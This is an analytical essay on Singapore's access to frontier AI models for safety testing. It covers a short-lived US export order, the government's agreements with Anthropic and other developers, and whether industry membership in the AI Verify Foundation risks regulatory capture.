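The order lasted less than three weeks, but the department could try the same thing again. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. The question stayed open because Anthropic complied and the department then backed down.

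Under the order, a developer's consent might not have been enough to give Singapore early access to its models. IMDA's staff are foreign persons under American law, so a company that had promised them early access in a voluntary memorandum would still have needed a licence to provide it. While the order was in force, The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026) called the order a warning sign for a country whose critical services could come to depend on a few foreign models.

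### The reply to Parliament

On 7 July the government answered three questions from another MP, Kenneth Tiong. He asked whether Singapore needed continued access to frontier AI, how the government would secure that access against further American restrictions, and, if Singapore did not need it, how far behind the frontier the country could acceptably be.

In its written reply, MDDI (2026) said that frontier models help with specific uses such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small part of demand. Capable models are already available for most other purposes. MDDI expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and said Singapore should "be realistic" and make the most of the models it can get. The ministry would form partnerships with several providers for resilience and keep arguing internationally for an open AI ecosystem. It didn't say how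 long a lag would be acceptable.

The ministry was frank about its weak bargaining position. It didn't claim that it could obtain an exemption from American controls, or that it had anything to threaten in return. It was also probably right that most businesses can manage with last year's model, since applications like a bank's customer service chatbot rarely need the newest one.

Safety testing is different because testers need pre-release access to find out what a new model can do before attackers have it. A tester who gets the model six months late may still learn a lot, but not in time to warn a hospital or a power company. The small share of demand that the ministry set aside therefore includes most of the work for which the American and British institutes seek early access.

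Having several providers gives only partial protection. It would have helped in June, when the order named one company and OpenAI's and Google's models stayed available. But all the companies Singapore made agreements with in 2026 are American, so a broader order could affect them all at once. Models with published weights are a better safeguard, since nobody can switch off a copy Singapore has already downloaded. In its May statement, MDDI expected open models to match Mythos's abilities within months. Singapore could then test those abilities without anyone's permission, but criminals would have the same access.

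Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has compared the country's position in AI to its position in aviation. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, she points out that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but still has to care how safely they build aircraft, because it runs a major airport. The comparison explains why a country that doesn't build frontier models would want to test them. But a voluntary testing agreement gives IMDA no power to keep an unsafe model out, the way a country can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land.

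### The agreement with Anthropic

Singapore's bargaining position had improved only a little by October. On 13 October, Senior Minister K. Shanmugam asked frontier developers to tell governments immediately when something went wrong. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies."

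The next day MDDI signed a memorandum with Anthropic. The two sides plan technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not name a sum of money. It committed to sharing information about incidents of concern "as quickly as we responsibly can", which partly meets Shanmugam's request but leaves the timing to Anthropic.

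Anthropic's regional policy head, Michael Sellitto, confirmed to reporters that the memorandum doesn't give Singapore priority access to frontier models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo (2026), in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Anthropic hopes to offer its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, which presumably means running them on servers there. That might suit banks that want to keep their data in the country, but it wouldn't have protected them from the American order in June, which covered foreign users wherever they were.

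*Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore ranks second of 121 countries for use of Claude relative to population, and that more than 1,500 GovTech officers use Anthropic's coding tool. GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. If heavy use and a large investment didn't secure early access, a vote at the Foundation probably wouldn't have either. The investment also gives the Singaporean state a financial interest in a company whose models its institute evaluates. Nothing public suggests that this has affected a test, but it is a good reason to publish the terms.

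Legal powers might not have given Singapore access quickly. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models, but Constantin reports that it has struggled to get them, including for Mythos. The EU's difficulty, despite its legal powers and large market, makes Singapore's preference for negotiation easier to understand.

### Do the agreements bypass the Foundation?

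The agreements arguably fill a gap that the Foundation was never designed to fill. It works mainly on applications and never had access to unreleased models, so the agreements did not take that access away. Its shared work has also continued. On the day MDDI signed with Anthropic, IMDA released its agents kit and the Foundation launched its accreditation programme. Some of the bilateral work should eventually reach members too. If Google DeepMind, IMDA and MLCommons finish their benchmarks, the Foundation could add them to Moonshot, where any company could use them.

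The less favourable reading is that IMDA is moving important decisions out of a forum with a public charter and into agreements whose texts outsiders can't read. The benchmarks offer some support for this. In May 2024 the Foundation was MLCommons' partner on safety benchmarks, and the chair of its governing committee invited others to join (Business Wire (2024)). In the Google partnership, the ministry names IMDA as the partner and doesn't mention the Foundation. This may mean little, since IMDA owns the Foundation and the same staff may be involved. But Google now directly helps design the tests, while its competitors on the committee may see only the finished version.

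The framework for trusted access is a clearer case because discussing who should get early access to an unreleased model, and on what conditions, mostly doesn't require the secrecy that testing does. The framework would affect banks, hospitals and every developer that sells in Singapore, and many of them belong to the Foundation. IMDA chose to develop it with one supplier, Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models and could profit if a cloud provider became the normal route to them. Microsoft may give excellent advice, but a smaller cloud company or a hospital might want different rules.

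It is too early to tell which reading is more accurate, because the agreements have produced little that outsiders can examine. The only finished work named in the announcements is the paper on agents, which Google and the three agencies had completed by the time the partnership began. Young and Yeo reported that Anthropic and the Singapore AI Safety Institute held a training session in October for experts from government and civil society, but a training session isn't a test result. The published accounts of the Microsoft memorandum give no deadline for the white paper. IMDA could bring the Foundation's members into that work by publishing a draft for comment, as it did with the first Starter Kit.

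## Whether membership brings more transparency or more capture

Google has a vote at the Foundation, belongs to the US consortium, and has separate agreements with the American, British and Singaporean governments. Each of these five arrangements with governments has its own rules, and outsiders can see much more of some arrangements than of others.

| | The Foundation | US agreements | US consortium | UK agreements | Singapore's direct agreements |
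|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the participants public? | Yes, in both classes | Five developers announced | Yes | Three memoranda and some testing partners | Four companies announced |
| Are the terms public? | The charter is, the membership agreements aren't | No | In outline | The memoranda are, the testing terms aren't | Apparently only in press releases |
| Are the deliberations public? | No, unless the committee waives confidentiality | No | Mostly not, but NIST invites comments on some drafts | No | No |
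| Are the findings public? | Tools, guidance and case studies, usually without scores | Some reports, but reportedly none since mid-2026 | NIST's guidance | Some, including damaging ones | One paper on agents so far |
| Who decides? | IMDA as owner, with guidance from a committee where companies have eight of nine votes | The center picks the tests, and developers pick the models they submit | NIST | The institute picks the tests, and developers pick the models they submit | The government and the company together |
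| Who pays? | Not published, though deployers may pay testers | Public money funds the center | Members bring their own resources, and NIST can't pay them | Public money funds the institute | Not published |
| What can the government do if a company refuses? | Overrule its vote, but not make it contribute | Test the public version, or use other powers such as export controls | Carry on without it | Test the public version | Test the public version or find another partner |

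The Foundation is the most open of the five about its rules, but it publishes few test results. The British institute keeps its testing terms private but has published how often named models attacked outsiders in its simulations. A reader needs published rules to see which companies can influence Singapore's next testing tool, but needs test results to decide whether to trust a particular model.

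None of these arrangements obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several forms of AI governance and finds that frontier developers' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. The commitments it assesses are public pledges and companies' own safety policies, not testing agreements. But its criticism that developers have no forum where they must justify their safety decisions applies to testing agreements too.

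### The case for membership

A company that advises officials privately can influence policy without the public knowing. In an example from research, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent proposal for science-based AI policy had business ties that the proposal didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. A reader who knew this might have judged the proposal differently. Anyone can look up which companies have votes at the Foundation.

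The AI Verify Foundation's *Membership Charter* also sets the same rules for members and non-members who contribute code. Both must certify where their code came from and accept the same open licence. Anyone may reuse the toolkit's technical documentation if they credit it. A university could therefore improve a fairness test, or publish a better one, without joining.

Members can also check one another. Rivals such as Google, Microsoft and AWS would probably spot a biased benchmark that an official who met with only one company might miss. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for frontier AI as a whole, in which several partly independent centres each have some power and watch the others. However, rivals are much less likely to object to a test that is too easy on all of them.

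The Foundation also depends less on any one company than a testing institute does. If Salesforce left, IBM or a general member could supply similar expertise, whereas only OpenAI can give the British institute access to OpenAI's next model. But this advantage comes mostly from the Foundation's choice of work. If it began testing unreleased models, it would need each developer's consent, as the institutes do, however many other members it had.

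### The case against membership

The most serious objection is that companies help choose what the Foundation works on. Suppose it can build three of ten proposed tests and asks the governing committee to rank them. One test would measure how often a supplier's update to a model changes the answers of applications already built on it. A bank would probably want this test, because an update could break a chatbot that had worked well for months. Each of the seven technology suppliers on the committee might rank it low, since the results would mostly bring them complaints, and the test would then lose without anyone conspiring or arguing against it.

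Because the committee meets in private, the bank might never learn that anyone had proposed the test. The bank could suggest it again, but couldn't answer the earlier objections without knowing what they were.

Critics and the public have no vote, although some general members might speak for them. The accountancy body ACCA told the AI Verify Foundation that it wanted to make sure AI "doesn't leave the users and public behind". The committee's chair could give ACCA a non-voting seat, but doesn't have to.

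The Foundation's critics can reasonably object that it gives formal power to suppliers and none to the people affected by their products. The American and British institutes give neither group a vote on their tests.

### What research on industry influence has found

Studies of AI policy suggest that influence over priorities is a bigger concern than open pressure on officials. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts, most of them in the United States. They described ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

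Agenda-setting included promoting default standards and choosing how to measure safety or fairness, which is close to what the Foundation does. One European interviewee thought the stage before anyone drafts a law may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. The equivalent stage at the Foundation is setting the product roadmap, where premier members have their clearest formal role.

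Most of the experts nevertheless didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. Their main worry was that rules would be too weak or never be adopted. Only three interviews dealt with companies using AI policy against competitors, Stigler's main concern. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation, so they would often have disagreed about whether a given rule served the public.

Wei and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a list of mechanisms, which may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before the US institute signed its first testing agreements, so they are evidence about the early debate over AI rules rather than about today's testing bodies. Still, most of the experts doubted that transparency requirements would be enough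 to curb industry influence, which is a useful warning about the charter.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues were much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to frame the public debate, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed readings of existing laws.

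Birhane and colleagues call the problem an emergency, whereas Wei and colleagues warned against declaring policy captured while the debate was still going on. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires a result that harms the public, while Birhane and colleagues counted the methods that can produce one, and state that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. News stories about political fights over regulation are also likely to describe more lobbying than a ministry sees in an ordinary week.

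Public consultations look less worrying than either study might suggest. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law.

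The study measured what people cited, not whether officials took their advice. A language model extracted the citations, and roughly four-fifths of those it found were correct. The study left out PDF comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, so the results mainly describe organisations. Tran and colleagues add that other researchers have found that businesses disproportionately influence final rules.

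The American findings apply better to IMDA's consultation on the first Starter Kit than to the governing committee. In the consultation, a hospital's comment could in principle count for as much as Google's. A company that can raise a concern at a private meeting has less need to write a public comment, so a study of comments would miss much of its influence.

### Can IMDA simply overrule its members?

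Defenders of the Foundation can reply that a company's vote hardly matters when IMDA owns the organisation. This is a good answer for cases where a company openly disagrees with IMDA, because IMDA could go ahead anyway.

IMDA's power to overrule is a weaker safeguard against influence over the agenda, because IMDA can't overrule a decision it doesn't know about. If no supplier proposes a test of model updates, officials would have to think of it themselves. They might, since they also talk to banks and hospitals through the sandbox. But officials consult the companies partly because the companies know which tests are worth building.

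The reply also depends on IMDA wanting something different from the suppliers. IMDA has to build up the digital economy, so it may share their preference for tests that are cheap and don't discourage customers. Giving a hospital and a consumer association votes would help more than giving IMDA stronger powers, because they would propose different tests and notice different omissions.

### Does voluntary guidance give companies anything to capture?

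The Foundation can't fine a company or ban a product. Its defenders can argue that companies have little to gain from capturing it, since they can already ignore any test they dislike.

Lawmakers often build on voluntary guidance when they need rules quickly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in the United States, where many bills rely on existing guidance and standards because their drafters found no settled way to judge AI systems or the people who test them. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets the state recognise independent AI evaluators, although it doesn't require companies to hire them. Illinois went further in July, requiring the largest frontier developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028.

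If Singapore made testing compulsory for hospitals or banks, its officials would very likely start from the Starter Kits. The companies' advice on the kits would still be legitimate, and a binding rule based on years of practical testing would probably be better than one written from scratch. But people who ignored the original consultation because the guide was voluntary should get another chance to comment, since a consumer group with three employees can't respond to every optional guide in case it later becomes law.

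Large companies can take part in many of these processes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work in the NIST consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, the Agentic AI Foundation and at least four other bodies. OpenAI is also a general member of the AI Verify Foundation. If one of these bodies adopted a test that OpenAI considered too strict, the company could promote another body's test instead, and few critics could follow the debate from one body to the next.

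### Is the threat of withdrawn access stronger than a vote?

A bilateral agreement gives the company no vote, but the company can stop supplying models. It may never need to threaten this, because officials know that a harsh report could lead it to refuse the next test. Google's vote in Singapore is at least public, whereas outsiders can't see whether a British official softened a sentence to keep Google cooperative.

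A government can easily lose access to the models it tests, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. On 25 September, Deccan Chronicle carried a Reuters story, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the explanation "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time within a month.

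The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). For about two weeks, though, Britain faced losing early access to two leading developers' models, and its published memoranda gave it no right to object.

The pressure in this case came from another government, so it wasn't capture by industry. The American government has also influenced access to new models in other ways. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers therefore don't fully control access, even if Britain and Singapore have very little power over it.

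The British institute doesn't seem to have become more timid. It published its critical report on GPT-6 Astra three days after the news of the White House request, when it would have had a strong reason to wait if it feared losing access, and it published its report on Mythos 5 in October. It may already have committed to publishing, but these reports are still better evidence of independence than a promise in a memorandum.

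In tests of unreleased models, the ability to withdraw probably gives a company more influence than one vote in nine would. At the Foundation, a vote may give it more, because the other members can replace most of what a departing company contributed. Google has both kinds of influence in Singapore, since it can vote on the Foundation's priorities and IMDA wants its help with benchmarks under the direct agreement.

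### Who pays the evaluators

Companies can also influence a test by choosing and paying the tester. Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier developers largely control who evaluates their systems, what the evaluators examine and what the public learns. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture, a general member of the Foundation. Kalkar and colleagues say disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

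They recommend separating the organisation that pays from the one that evaluates. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in more work for independent evaluators.

Their advice would also suit Singapore's sandbox, where deployers choose and pay their testers and would receive any subsidy that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation introduce. IMDA could instead put the subsidy into a common fund, assign a qualified tester to each application and pay the tester directly. Deployers would lose some freedom to choose a specialist they trust, but testers would no longer risk their fees by reporting a serious fault.

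Public institutes can depend on companies for equipment as well as models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes judging evaluation arrangements by power, access, adequacy and independence. It notes that developers offer free credits for safety research and that cloud companies run academic programmes in Africa. It also describes a 2025 international test of AI agents in which Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. A public institute that does original work like this and has no company on its board can still need a company's credits or servers to run its tests.

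### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation is a useful comparison because it is also a membership body for AI testing, but no government owns it. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source software projects, launched it on 17 June 2026. Appia's 13 initial members include Mastercard, Siemens and Ericsson. At least four of the 13 also belong to the AI Verify Foundation: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Armilla AI, which assesses AI systems and offers ways to reduce their risks.

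Appia's members plan to turn broad international standards into detailed requirements that an assessor can check. The requirements will come in modules, so a company can use only the ones relevant to its product. Companies can then pass evidence along the supply chain. For example, a model developer might show that its model meets a security module, and a hospital that builds a chatbot on the model could reuse this evidence instead of repeating the checks.

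This could save a lot of work, particularly for a small deployer that can't examine the model itself, though the hospital would still have to test its own chatbot. It also makes the wording of each module very important, because if the security module is too easy, every product that relies on the developer's evidence inherits the weakness.

The members write these requirements. Nemko Digital, part of a testing and certification group that has joined Appia, says that the working groups are open to all members and that joining early is "the chance to shape the criteria". Nemko may later sell assessments against criteria it helped write, much like the accredited firms that advised on Singapore's programme.

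Appia seems fairer than the Foundation in one respect. Mastercard and Siemens, which use a lot of AI in their own businesses, can help write Appia's requirements on the same footing as Google, whereas the banks and hospitals in Singapore's Foundation have no vote. But Appia's initial list has no government, university, trade union or consumer group.

Appia also has no public owner that could order it to add a test its members didn't want. The Linux Foundation describes it as neutrally governed, and it may well be neutral between Google and Microsoft, but that doesn't protect a patient who wants stricter requirements than any of the companies do. If IMDA doesn't use its power on the patient's behalf, MPs can at least ask a minister why.

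One advantage of having no state owner is that Appia can't easily present its specifications as government policy, so a regulator that wants to use them would have to adopt them openly. At Singapore's Foundation, company advice is harder to tell apart from government guidance, because IMDA owns the Foundation and also writes the Starter Kits.

### What would count as evidence of capture

The clearest evidence of capture would be a record showing that the Foundation planned a test, members objected because their products would do badly, and the Foundation then dropped or weakened the test without a good technical reason. There should also be some sign that the public was worse off, such as a fault the test would have caught.

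A dropped test wouldn't by itself show capture. Microsoft might object to a benchmark because its answers were wrong, and the Foundation would be right to listen. A finished guide that suited the companies wouldn't be enough either. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's point that a rule can match a group's preferences without the group having captured the regulator.

The Foundation's published charter, guidance and case studies don't describe a member getting a test dropped. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because such documents would be unlikely to mention it.

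Published drafts can help critics look for capture. Birhane and colleagues say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Because successive drafts were public, critics could follow those changes and knew which ones to ask about. To show capture, they would still need evidence that companies caused the changes.

Researchers in Singapore would have fewer ways to find out. Tran and colleagues used the Freedom of Information Act to request 146 of the American comments that weren't public. Singapore has no general freedom of information law, so outsiders depend on what IMDA and the Foundation choose to release, or on questions in Parliament.

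The Foundation could let people judge members' influence more fairly without publishing its discussions. Suppose it released figures showing that it had adopted 15 of 20 suggestions from voting members and five of 20 from general members. The gap could reflect the voting members' influence, or large suppliers might have made better suggestions. Independent engineers could rate all 40 without knowing who sent them. If, among equally rated suggestions, the Foundation had adopted a much larger share of those from voting members, that would be good evidence that votes bring influence. It would not show that the influence had made the tests worse for the public, which would require separate evidence.

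Another way to check for capture is to compare the foundation's tools and guidance from before and after AWS, Dell and Resaro recently gained votes, and see whether the later versions favour the new voters' interests more. Much else changed in the same period, most obviously the spread of AI agents, so a shift towards AWS's products would be weak evidence of capture. The evidence would be much stronger if AWS had opposed a test as a general contributor and that test disappeared soon after AWS gained a vote.
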